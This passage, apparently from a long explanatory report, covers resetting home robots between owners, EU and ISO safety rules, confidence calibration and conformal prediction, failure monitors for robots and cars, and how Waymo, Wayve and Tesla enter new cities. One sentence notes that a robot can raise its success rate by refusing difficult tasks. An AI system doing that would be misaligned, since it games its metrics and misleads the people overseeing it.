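| Map and no-go zones | Replace, and keep the old map only if the robot will return | Erase |
| Notes on where things are | Rewrite | Erase |
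| Habits, such as how to fold towels | Keep | Erase |
| Camera and sound recordings | Delete those no longer needed | Erase, including the company's copies |
| Weights tuned in the home | Switch off and compare with the general model | Erase |
| Accounts and remote access | Check | Revoke |
| Sensor calibration | Keep | Keep |
| General skills and safety limits | Keep | Keep |

Weights tuned in the old home need the most care, because nobody can read them to see what the robot learned. They may combine a useful way of folding towels with a reach that fits only the old worktop. If the maker provides a switch to turn them off, the owner can try a few chores with and without them. A new owner should never receive these weights, because they work badly in another home and may retain traces of the images they were trained on. Neural networks can memorize some of their training data.

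How easy it is to reset a robot depends on how it was trained. Xu and colleagues' small network is separate from the main model, so a reset can delete it. Recap changes the main model, so a reset has to reinstall the general version. That should be the current release, because the factory version may lack later safety fixes. If the tuned model runs in the cloud, as in Physical Intelligence's service, a reset button on the robot works only if it also deletes the copy on the server.

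Resetting a robot doesn't undo the use of its recordings to pre-train a model for many robots. The company can delete the files and leave them out of the next training run, but the current weights will still reflect them. European data-protection law lets people request deletion of their personal data, though removing its influence from a trained network usually means retraining. Owners therefore have more control over their recordings when they decide whether to share them than when they sell the robot.

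### Who checks the robot afterwards

Usually the maker tests new software before releasing it, and only the owner checks how it behaves in a particular home. ISO 13482, an international safety standard from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. Makers who follow it assess the risks, design out hazards where possible, add protective measures and warn users about the remaining dangers. The hazards include wrong autonomous decisions and navigation errors. But the standard is voluntary in itself, and its 2014 edition gives little guidance on robots whose model weights change after sale.

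The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Before sale, makers must consider the hazards that could arise as the machine learns in the ways they intend. Learning must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space, and neither the machine nor its operator may change safety settings in a way that creates danger. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a child approaches, an independent body must assess the machine. A maker can avoid that requirement by leaving such functions to a fixed controller, which is also the safer design for a robot that practises at home.

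The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their decisions and keep it available for a year. A reset before a sale should keep these records, preferably without images of the family.

A company that makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the maker's legal duties. A firm that resells used robots with its own tuned weights could take on these duties if the maker hadn't planned for the change and it created a new hazard or increased a risk. Owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt.

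Some of this may not apply to home robots. The regulation excludes household appliances already covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, so it generally doesn't apply to robot vacuums. A humanoid that does chores is harder to classify. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which applies to consumer products where more specific EU rules don't, also lists learning functions among the factors to consider in judging whether a product is safe.

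Under these rules, no inspector visits the new home, so the owner should check the robot after a move, a reset or a major update. The owner should find the stop button, keep children and pets out of the room, and watch the robot do each chore once with plastic cups before letting it handle glass.

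## Detecting when a new place exceeds a robot's competence

An owner can watch a home robot do each chore once, and a safety driver can ride in a driverless car for a few months. After that, the software has to detect on its own when it can't handle a situation. It can use confidence scores, disagreement among several networks, or a separate detector that monitors the policy as it runs. All of these need a threshold for raising an alarm, and a threshold chosen in the old place may be wrong in the new one.

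### What a confidence of 90% should mean

If a detector labels 100 objects with 90% confidence each, about 90 of the labels should be right. Engineers call this property confidence calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Here ŷ is the network's answer, y is the right answer and p̂ is the network's confidence. To measure how far a network falls short, engineers sort its n answers into bins by confidence. They take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin Bₘ, then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

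ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a detector gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, of which 24 are right. Its accuracy is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second, so its confidence is too high by 5 and 10 percentage points. Weighting these gaps by each group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. Guo and colleagues typically found calibration errors of 4 to 10 points in image and text classifiers.

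Their preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output z by a number T before converting it into a probability. For a yes-or-no question, the new confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). A temperature of 2 turns 90% confidence into 75%, and a temperature of 0.5 turns 90% into 99%. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples not used in training. For one image classifier, this reduced the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points.

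The method assumes that those labelled examples resemble the inputs the network will receive later, which may not be true after a move. With the old temperature, answers scored at 90% confidence might be right nine times in ten in the old city but only seven times in ten in the new one.

Temperature scaling can even make matters worse on new data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The effect on ECE was mixed, but confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings. The temperatures were below 1, which pushes every score towards 0% or 100%. An object detector could have the same problem, because the arithmetic is the same.

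Fitting a new temperature without local labels requires an estimate of the network's accuracy in the new place. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that too high an estimate hides overconfidence. If the network's average confidence is 85% and its true accuracy is 70%, engineers who estimate its accuracy at 85% will conclude that nothing needs correcting.

A well-calibrated detector can also be inaccurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study in which recalibration improved the confidence scores on foggy street images, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In another study it describes, a detector tested on an unfamiliar driving dataset erred mostly by missing objects, which recalibration can't fix because a missed object has no confidence score to correct.

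### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around an output and guarantees how often the margin will be wide enough. Suppose a car's software predicts where each cyclist will be in three seconds. Engineers compare 99 such predictions with where the cyclists went and find that the 90th smallest error is 1.8 m. If the software draws a circle of that radius around each new prediction, the circle will contain the cyclist at least 90% of the time.

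The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order wouldn't change any probabilities. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument doesn't depend on how good the network is. For n calibration errors and a permitted failure rate α, the threshold is the error with rank

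⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

In a new city, the errors may be larger. If 30% of them exceed 1.8 m, the circle contains the cyclist only 70% of the time, although the software still treats it as a 90% circle. Learned planners do face this risk. When Li and colleagues moved one to new areas, its errors failed a test of exchangeability.

Engineers can restore the guarantee by collecting errors in the new city and using them to set a new threshold. They need at least 9 cases for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. With exactly 9 cases, the 90% threshold is the largest error. More cases are better because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of cases the engineers might have collected, and coverage varies from set to set. The true coverage of a 90% threshold is typically within about 3 points of its target with 99 cases, and within about 1 point with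 999.

The cases also have to represent the city. Ninety-nine cyclists at one junction on a sunny morning are weak evidence about the rest of the city at night. Even a representative sample guarantees only average coverage. If a fifth of the cases come from roundabouts, coverage could be 60% there and 98% elsewhere and still average 90%.

Local labels for predicted movements are easy to collect, because the car can wait three seconds and measure where the cyclist went. Labels for object recognition usually need a person. Recalibration may widen the circle from 1.8 m to, say, 3 m. The margin then reflects the car's actual error in the new place, but the car has to brake earlier and leave more room because its predictions are no better than before.

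### Disagreement among several models

Another warning sign is disagreement among networks trained for the same job. Networks that start from different random weights and train on different samples of the data tend to agree in situations the data cover well and differ elsewhere.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tried this in a driving simulator. Each network k learned to estimate the likelihood qₖ that an expert driver would follow path y in scene x. The warning signal was the variance of these estimates:

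u(y) = Varₖ [log qₖ(y | x)]

Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one simulated town, then had them drive through roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that the town lacked. They collected 50 scenes that led to crashes and looked at the signal four seconds before each crash, or about 56 m before impact at 50 km/h. Disagreement among the networks was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single network was not. They gave no detection rate to compare with later work.

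The researchers also used the networks to choose safer paths. Each network scored the possible paths, and the software picked the one whose lowest score was highest. With this method, it completed 42% of roundabout drives without an infraction, compared with 20% for the best earlier methods. In some failures, the software detected that the situation was unfamiliar but had no safe path to offer. The researchers therefore added a version that asked an expert driver to take over when the networks disagreed strongly, then trained on what the driver did. More of these demonstrations improved the success rate, though the method was prone to forgetting what it had learned earlier.

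### Failure detectors for household robots

An unfamiliar kitchen doesn't necessarily make a robot fail, and robots also drop things in familiar ones. *EqC* (2026) argues that a monitor should therefore predict failure, because one that only detects novelty will request help even when the robot is working well.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two signals to predict failures. The first is the error a small network makes when copying the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The small network is trained on observations from successful runs, so its error is low on familiar observations and high on strange ones. The second signal is how widely the movements vary when the policy generates many of them for the same view. The policy is fairly certain if the movements fall into a few clear groups, such as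 two ways of gripping a mug, and uncertain if they are scattered.

The table shows results across three simulated and two real tasks. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the detector raised an alarm at any point. The last column gives the average time at which a correct warning came, as a share of the maximum run length.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of warning |
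|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high, sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals high, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal high, constant thresholds | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal high, sensitive thresholds | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last rule caught every failure by raising an alarm on almost every run. The first rule gives the best balance, but its alarms are less useful when the robot fails less often. At the 44% failure rate of Figure's humanoid, about two-thirds of the alarms would be justified. If a robot failed at only one chore in ten, fewer than a quarter would be.

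Römer and colleagues set the thresholds with 10 successful runs for each real task and 50 for each simulated one, so an owner or installer could plausibly do the same in a new home. Conformal prediction limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but not with the sensitive thresholds in the table. It gives no guarantee about missed failures. The tests changed the objects and starting positions, but not the room.

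Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *SAFECAST*. They calibrated an existing detector, which reads a policy's internal signals, in ordinary conditions, then tested it on a real robot arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were justified. With the π0 policy, the detector scored 0.41, below the 0.73 that raising an alarm on every run would have scored.

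Training and calibrating the detector on extra runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions raised the score to 0.54, still below that crude baseline. With another policy, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for constant alarms. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that the extra runs don't restore the conformal guarantee, and that the detector could still fail on changes unlike those in the extra runs.

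Later detectors are better, but guarantees from familiar tasks still don't reliably hold on new ones. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a detector only on the part of each failed run before things went wrong. They set its threshold to meet targets for both false alarms and failures caught before they happened. On familiar tasks, the detector met both targets every time the method certified a threshold. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of those cases, compared with 0% to 21% for earlier detectors. The detector also predicts the type of failure, which helps in choosing a response, and it adds less than a millisecond per step.

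Two other results give an idea of the accuracy to expect on real robots. *RAFAIL* (2026) detects failures by tracking relationships such as the one between the gripper and an object. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failures and successes it classified correctly, was 73.4% on three real tasks, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), Römer, Seeliger and colleagues measured disagreement among a few copies of a policy and detected failures with accuracy 8 points higher than existing methods. They also used the disagreement to decide which tasks people should demonstrate next. With the same number of demonstrations, this raised average success on three real tasks from 39% to 47%, so a warning signal can also make local training more efficient.

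### Monitors for driving

A driverless car can check its predictions against what other road users do next. One large error may mean little, so monitors often add up the excess over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the latest prediction error and k is an allowance for normal error. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit. Suppose errors usually average 0.5 m and k is 0.7 m. If the average rises to 0.9 m in a new city, S grows by about 0.2 m per step and passes a limit of 2 m after about ten steps. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but delay the warning.

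*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that normal prediction errors switch between several patterns as traffic changes. A monitor that tracked these patterns detected unfamiliar scenes faster, and with fewer false alarms, than one that assumed a single pattern. But such tests may not resemble a move. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), the unfamiliar scenes were recordings in which the researchers had shifted road users' paths by up to a metre. A new city also changes the roads, the vehicles and the way people drive, so a company can't use these results to estimate how many failures a monitor would catch there.

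Looking further ahead gives an earlier warning but can cause needless interventions. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor that looked one step ahead wrongly rejected 1% of normal behaviour but reacted too late to real problems. Looking six steps ahead raised the false rejections to 11%. The researchers preferred four steps, which gave 8%. The rate fell to 2% at eight steps, and this irregularity suggests the test was too small to show how many steps are best.

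### What the robot can do after a warning

Slowing down is the mildest response. With a half-second delay and firm braking, a car needs about 23 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 10 m from 30 km/h. But the trip takes longer, and an unexpectedly slow car can be a hazard on a fast road. For a robot arm, moving slowly reduces the force of a collision, though it won't stop the arm from grasping the wrong object.

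Stopping prevents further mistakes only if the robot is in a safe position. A car that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind, and a humanoid can't safely cut its power while carrying a pan. Staying stopped can also hurt performance. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) added safeguards to a simulated planner, including one that held a stationary car until the road was clear. Scenes with incidents fell from 103 to 90, but the average driving score fell from 0.936 to 0.924 because the held car lagged behind the human driver it was compared with.

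A remote person can resolve situations that the software can't, but the person has to be paid and the robot has to wait. If a robot attempts ten chores a day and fails at one, the first alarm rule in the table would make it call for help about four times a day, and three of those calls would be unnecessary. A thousand such robots would make about 4,000 calls a day, which at two minutes each would take more than 130 hours of work. The person can also give the wrong answer, as a remote assistant did in Austin.

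Declining a task is safest before the robot has started. A warning that comes 30% of the way through a chore may leave a drawer open and half the dishes on the floor. A driverless car company can look for gaps in its driving data in advance. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) counted traffic situations in about 120 hours of driving from each of two cities. Combinations of situations occurred more than twice as often on average in the Singapore data as in the Boston data, but Boston had more examples of following another vehicle. A planner trained on one city could avoid situations that its data hardly cover. Declining tasks means lost fares for a car company and leaves a home robot's owner to do the chore. A company should also count declined tasks, because a robot can raise its success rate by refusing difficult ones.

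### Confidently wrong in a familiar-looking place

Monitors are weakest against concept shift, when the new place looks like the old one but requires different behaviour. Several networks trained only in Boston could all choose the right-hand side of an empty road in Singapore with high confidence, so neither novelty nor disagreement would trigger an alarm. A monitor trained on the same recordings as the planner has no information that would reveal the error, but a rule that takes the driving side from the map could reveal it.

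High confidence in object recognition can also be misleading. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated crashes in which another road user was placed in the car's way. In 95.9% of one planner's collisions, the car had detected the other road user and still hit it. A monitor that checked only recognition would have had little basis for intervening in those cases.

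A safety check can also fail because it relies on the same faulty information as the planner. In *Guarded Latent TransFuser*, a guard was supposed to move planned paths away from the edge of the road. It acted in only 27 of the 113 cases when the car left the road, mostly because the planner's map didn't show the edge. Such a guard would be more likely to work if it used a surveyed map or a separate sensor.

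In a home, the error may go unnoticed even after the chore is over. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies runs that a robot's automatic check records as successes even though the task failed. These runs can enter the training data as good examples, and the next version of the policy learns to repeat the mistake.

After a move, a company should also have people check a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm, because reviewing only the runs that did will never uncover unnoticed failures. If they find no failures in 300 independent runs, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of unnoticed failures is below 1%.

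## How companies bring driverless cars to a new city or country

People can check a sample of trips only after the cars start work, so a company first has to decide whether its software is ready for the new streets. Waymo surveys a city and drives there for months before it takes the human out of the car. Wayve uses one model in many cities and keeps a safety driver at the wheel. Tesla sells driver assistance to the public and relies on car owners to supervise it.

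### Waymo's steps

The company follows roughly the same steps everywhere:

1. **Manual driving.** Specialists drive a small fleet around the city to map it and record its traffic.
2. **Supervised driving.** The software drives while a specialist sits in the driver's seat and reports local peculiarities. Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025) describes a plan to start in the downtown core and spread outwards.
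3. **Comparison.** Engineers compare the driving with a baseline that the company already trusts. They also test the software in a virtual replica of the city.
4. **Refinement.** They adjust the software where the city requires it and test it again.
5. **Driverless trips for employees.** The specialist leaves the car.
6. **Public rides.** Waymo first invites people from a waiting list and later opens the service to everyone.

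Steps 2 to 4 overlap because each adjustment needs more driving to test it. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains how the company decides whether its cars are ready, using twelve criteria that include performance in the intended location, known risks and monitoring for new ones. Waymo applies the same criteria to major software updates and new vehicle models. Its own safety committees make the decision, so the public has to rely on their judgement until crash data is available.

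The table gives the dates for two cities.

| Step | Nashville | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | September 2025 | September 2, 2025 |
| Driving without a specialist | February 2026 | Announced July 8, 2026 |
| First public riders | April 7, 2026 | September 1, 2026 |

Waymo started in Denver with about a dozen cars and human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025). In Nashville, its first riders could travel within 60 square miles, and it opened the service to everyone in June (Waymo, 2026).

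Companies repeat some steps after the launch. In August, six months after its first public rides in Dallas, Waymo was about to start driverless tests on the city's freeways, which it called the last step before offering freeway routes to riders. A car that is ready for a city's streets may still need separate testing for its freeways or its airport.

### Do new cities need fewer changes?

Waymo wrote in November 2025 that the local peculiarities it has to adjust for are "becoming fewer with every city". Panigrahi, its chief product officer, told Fast Company (2025) that work in Los Angeles had gone faster because the cars had already dealt with fast roads in Phoenix and narrow ones in San Francisco. He said the work went faster in Austin than in Los Angeles, and faster still in Atlanta.

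This is plausible, because what the software learns in one place can help in another. Waymo credits its rain tests in Miami with helping it serve riders in wet weather in California and Phoenix. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of road works, where new cities added little after the first ten.

But the speed of a launch is weak evidence about the number of local changes, because it also depends on permits, depots and the supply of cars. Waymo announced Denver and Nashville in the same month, but Denver took about five months longer to launch. Denver was also among the first cities to get a new vehicle, the Ojai, and The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that Waymo had picked the city for its cold weather. The later launch therefore doesn't show that Denver needed more software changes.

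To check the claim, outsiders would need to know how many local changes Waymo made in each city, counted by the same rules, and how many miles it drove to find them. Suppose engineers made 40 changes after a million miles in one city and 20 after 200,000 miles in the next. The count halved, but the rate rose from 40 to 100 per million miles, so the count may have fallen only because the company stopped looking sooner.

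A better test would measure the software before any local changes. Waymo could drive the same distance in each new city and publish how far performance fell below the baseline. It would also have to count problems it found only after launch, such as its cars' trouble with school buses in Austin. Even then, a trend across American cities might not continue abroad, for example in London and Singapore, which Waymo also plans to serve and where traffic keeps left.

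### Wayve's one model for many countries

Wayve licenses its driving software to carmakers. According to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, the software uses no HD maps or location-specific engineering. It therefore has to learn about a country's roads mainly from recordings.

Wayve began expanding to the United States in October 2024. Its model had learned to drive in Britain, so the cars had to adapt to keeping right, turning right on red lights and merging onto freeways. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve first tried the model without any American training data. The company then collected 500 hours of local driving over eight weeks. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, with this data, the model was approaching its British performance in cities and on highways, though UKTN (2025) describes performance in the two countries as equivalent.

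Five hundred hours is very little driving, about 15,000 miles at an average of 30 mph. Ten cars could cover that in eight weeks by each driving about an hour a day. The model could presumably reuse most of what it had learned in Britain, such as how to follow a car or give way to a pedestrian, and needed local data mainly to learn what was different. Wayve also reported that training on British, American and German data together improved performance, which fits the results with household robots trained in many homes.

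In Japan, Wayve's cars drove from the first day without local training. EVMagz reports that performance then doubled within a month, with only 1% of the data coming from local recordings. Within three months, Wayve had one model for all its markets, with 2% of its data from Japan. The company put the performance gains at 275% in Japan, 210% in the United States, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain.

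These percentages are hard to interpret. One per cent of a very large dataset could be thousands of hours. Wayve also measured the gains with its own internal metrics, so outsiders cannot tell whether a 275% improvement made the cars drive well or only less badly. Because performance rose in Britain too, some of the improvement in Japan probably came from changes to the model or from data recorded elsewhere.

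### Ninety cities in ninety days

The investor also says Wayve has driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without tuning its model for any of them. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the first 90, which the company visited in 90 days. The cars drove for over 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas, on routes that included hairpin bends in the Alps and narrow backstreets in Yokohama.

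Wayve had never run its test cars in 62% of the 90 cities, but carmakers and other fleets had supplied a little data from 47% of the 90. Only 14%, or about 13 cities, were entirely absent from the data and so count as zero-shot in the strict sense. In the others, Wayve avoided an extra round of local tuning, but the model may already have learned something about the city.

This is still an impressive result for a driver-assistance system. A carmaker can't survey every town its customers might visit, so it needs a model that can handle hundreds of them without preparing for each one. The result is much weaker as evidence for driverless operation, because a person supervised all the driving. A car could drive in 500 cities whether its safety driver took over every 20 miles or every 20,000, so a list of cities doesn't show how often the driver took over. Takeover rates for each city would help,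 if Wayve also reported what would probably have happened without each takeover.

### Tesla in China and Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary streets, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. In February 2025, Tesla released a version for city streets in China.

Tesla had unusually little local data for China. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that China didn't allow the company to send its cars' recordings abroad and that the United States didn't allow it to train its driving system in China. Tesla therefore used internet videos of Chinese streets, together with simulation. Musk expected trouble with bus lanes, which are open to cars only at certain hours and have cameras for issuing automatic fines.

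Tesla drivers in China posted videos of their cars entering bus lanes and bicycle lanes, and some received fines. The videos don't show how often this happened, because people are more likely to post a mistake than an uneventful trip. A bus lane looks the same at 8 a.m. and 11 a.m., but the rule for using it changes, so this is a concept shift, which more footage alone can't correct. Reuters reported in March 2025 that engineers from Baidu, a Chinese technology company, were helping Tesla make better use of Baidu's data on lane markings and traffic signals.

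Tesla needed approval before it could sell the system in Europe. European rules on driver assistance didn't allow everything the system does, such as initiating lane changes while the driver's hands are off the wheel, so Tesla sought an exemption through the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. In November 2025, after more than a year of preparation, Tesla was still waiting. The company said it had by then tested the system on over a million kilometres of roads in 17 European countries.

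Tesla had far more local driving data before its European launch than before its Chinese one. Regulation caused the difference, since the software was similar in both cases. Drivers in China found some of the system's local faults themselves and paid the fines that resulted.

### Three ways to enter a new place

| | Waymo | Wayve | Tesla's driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | HD map, made in advance | No HD map | No HD map |
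| Local data | Months of driving in each city | From none to 500 hours for a country | Public videos in China; over a million km of tests in Europe |
| Supervision after launch | Nobody in the driver's seat | Safety driver in tests | The car's owner |
| Time | 7 months in Nashville, 12 in Denver | First day in Japan; 8 weeks of data in the US | Over a year of preparation in Europe |

The three times in the last row are not directly comparable because they do not all have the same end point. Wayve's first day in Japan was the start of supervised driving, which Waymo reaches early in its procedure. Waymo's seven months ended with members of the public riding in driverless cars.

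Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls improving driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* reads this as a criticism of Tesla. The argument is that a supervising driver helps the car through difficult situations, often without noticing, so the developer never learns what the software would have done alone.

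That is a weakness of supervised miles, but Waymo has a commercial interest in the conclusion and itself relies on supervised driving before each launch. Tesla and Wayve can collect experience from many more places than a robotaxi company can survey. Tesla now offers a robotaxi service in limited areas of Miami, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to The Colorado Sun. Its record there will be better evidence on this question than the companies' arguments.

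Companies disagree less about maps than it seems. Waymo treats its map as another input alongside its sensors, and says it uses HD maps to "jump-start" validation so that the service can be driverless from the first public trip. Wayve and Tesla don't need that head start because a person is at the wheel on the first trip.

### What a new city's own miles can prove

Before launching in a new place, a company has to show that its cars are safe there too. Engineers call this re-validation. The miles driven there can't provide that proof for rare crashes.

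Suppose that crashes of a certain kind happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is

P(0) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing none. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 25,000 miles without a crash, the cars' true crash rate could still be as high as one every 8,300 miles. To show that the cars are at least as safe as people, a company needs enough crash-free miles, n, that 3/n is no higher than the human crash rate per mile.

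Waymo estimates that over 270 million miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers, or 3.8 per million miles, and about 0.7 per million miles for Waymo. The American rate for traffic deaths is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. The last column below assumes 100 cars that each drive 150 miles a day.

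| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 3.8 per million miles | 790,000 | 53 days |
| Death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million | 46 years |

A company can therefore check its injury-crash rate within a few months of launch. It may need longer than 53 days, because even a fleet as safe as Waymo's has about a 42% chance of at least one injury crash in 790,000 miles. With one crash, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs 1.25 million miles instead. No city's own record will be long enough at launch to check the death rate.

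Miles driven with a specialist aboard are harder to evaluate. If the specialist brakes for a cyclist, nobody knows for certain whether the software would have braked a moment later. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the takeover, but the result depends on how well they simulate the cyclist.

### Evidence from other cities and simulation

A company has to rely on its record elsewhere to make claims about rare crashes in a new city. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) cited 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. That figure couldn't have come from those three cities, because public service was only beginning there. Waymo's later analysis, with data through June 2026, covers five other cities: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

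If people have injury crashes as often in the new city as in the old ones, Waymo's injury crash rate there would have to be more than five times its rate elsewhere before its cars lost their advantage over human drivers. Most local peculiarities are unlikely to change the average that much.

The margin is less informative when the new city has conditions that the old ones lack. The five cities in the analysis get little snow, so the 270 million miles driven there provide almost no evidence about how the cars would perform in a Denver winter. Waymo has to rely on separate tests for that. Waymo (2025) says that its newest system draws on years of winter driving in Michigan, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. An average can also hide a serious fault in a situation the cars seldom encounter, such as a tram crossing.

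Simulation can supply those rare situations in large numbers. Waymo, which favours closed-loop simulation, says it has driven tens of billions of simulated miles. But the 3/n bound then applies to the simulated city. If a billion simulated miles pass without a death, the death rate in the simulator is probably below 3 per billion miles. That result applies to the real streets only if the simulator includes whatever is dangerous there, and it won't include a local habit that nobody has noticed.

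Companies have good reason to launch in stages. A small first service limits the harm if the cars turn out to be less safe than results from other cities suggested, and it provides driving data that can reveal a large error in that prediction. A company should decide before launch what crash rate would make it stop expanding, because it will be under pressure to explain away the first few crashes.

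### Permits for a new operating area

California requires a company to amend its permit before it enters a new area. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules finalized in April 2026, lists seven changes that need approval. The others include new road types, a different vehicle model, new operating hours and a rise in top speed of more than 15 mph. For an ordinary car, the company has to:

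- submit an updated safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe;
- test for at least 25,000 autonomous miles across the intended operating limits;
- certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside those limits;
- certify that it has a process for keeping its map data up to date; and
- notify local authorities of the roads, hours and starting date.

Driving 25,000 miles can reveal only common problems, as the 3/n bound shows. A fault that appears once every 1,000 miles on average will almost certainly turn up, but one that appears once every 25,000 miles has a 37% chance of not appearing. The rule also applies to the intended operating limits as a whole, so it doesn't clearly require all the miles to be driven in the new city. Companies therefore have to rely mostly on the safety case to show that their cars are safe. The law firm Covington (2026)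 advises companies to allow for the extra time when they plan such changes.

In California, a company that wants to charge passengers also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how this worked for San Diego. The motor vehicle department approved the larger area on November 21, 2025, under the earlier rules. Waymo filed its updated passenger safety plan on January 28, 2026, and commission staff approved it on August 14, after asking for more information about unaccompanied children and major disruptions. Waymo carried its first public riders there 18 days later. The commission had taken only six weeks to approve an expansion around Los Angeles in 2024.

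San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say in whether the service came. The commission's staff ruled that neither objection was a valid ground for protest, because driving safety is the motor vehicle department's responsibility and the commission had already declined to give cities a veto. A city can still tell the company or the department about local hazards.

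Waymo's permitted operating limits are broader than its service. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) lists limits that include all road types, speed limits and hours, as well as rain and fog, but exclude driverless operation on roads with widespread snow or ice. The company can narrow these limits for some or all of its cars, for example at certain times or in certain weather. Waymo describes its technology in the filing as "highly transferable", but promises a full validation before driverless operation in any new area.

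Many countries in Europe and elsewhere use United Nations vehicle regulations. An authority approves a type of vehicle, and other countries that apply the regulation generally recognize the approval. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads. The system must obey the traffic rules of the country where it is operating, so a car that crosses a border may need different software behaviour even when its original approval is still valid. The maker must also report changes to the approved type, and the authority decides whether they need new tests. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which adds requirements for a safety case, an audit of the maker's safety management and monitoring after launch.

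Under a 2021 German law, the federal motor transport authority approves the driverless vehicle, and a state authority approves the area where it will run. Waymo, which plans to operate in Munich, therefore needs approval for the area as well as for its cars. California also requires permission for each new area, but its second agency examines the service to passengers, while the German state authority examines whether the area is suitable.

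Some places require much less. When Waymo arrived in Minneapolis in November 2025, Minnesota's transport department told Axios that the state had no legislation specific to automated vehicles, though their operators had to obey existing laws. A company may need two approvals to expand from Los Angeles to San Diego but no special permit to start testing in another state, even if the roads and weather there are much less like those its software has already handled.

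## Failures recorded after driverless cars entered new cities

Some faults are discovered only after a company's cars are in service, whatever permits it has. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns the cars and updates their software itself, so nobody has to take them to a garage.

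Two of the recalls followed failures in cities that Waymo had entered fairly recently. Its cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and one drove into a flood in San Antonio. Waymo's cars have also made serious mistakes in Phoenix and San Francisco, which it has served for years, so being new to a city may not explain these failures.

### How a move can raise the failure rate

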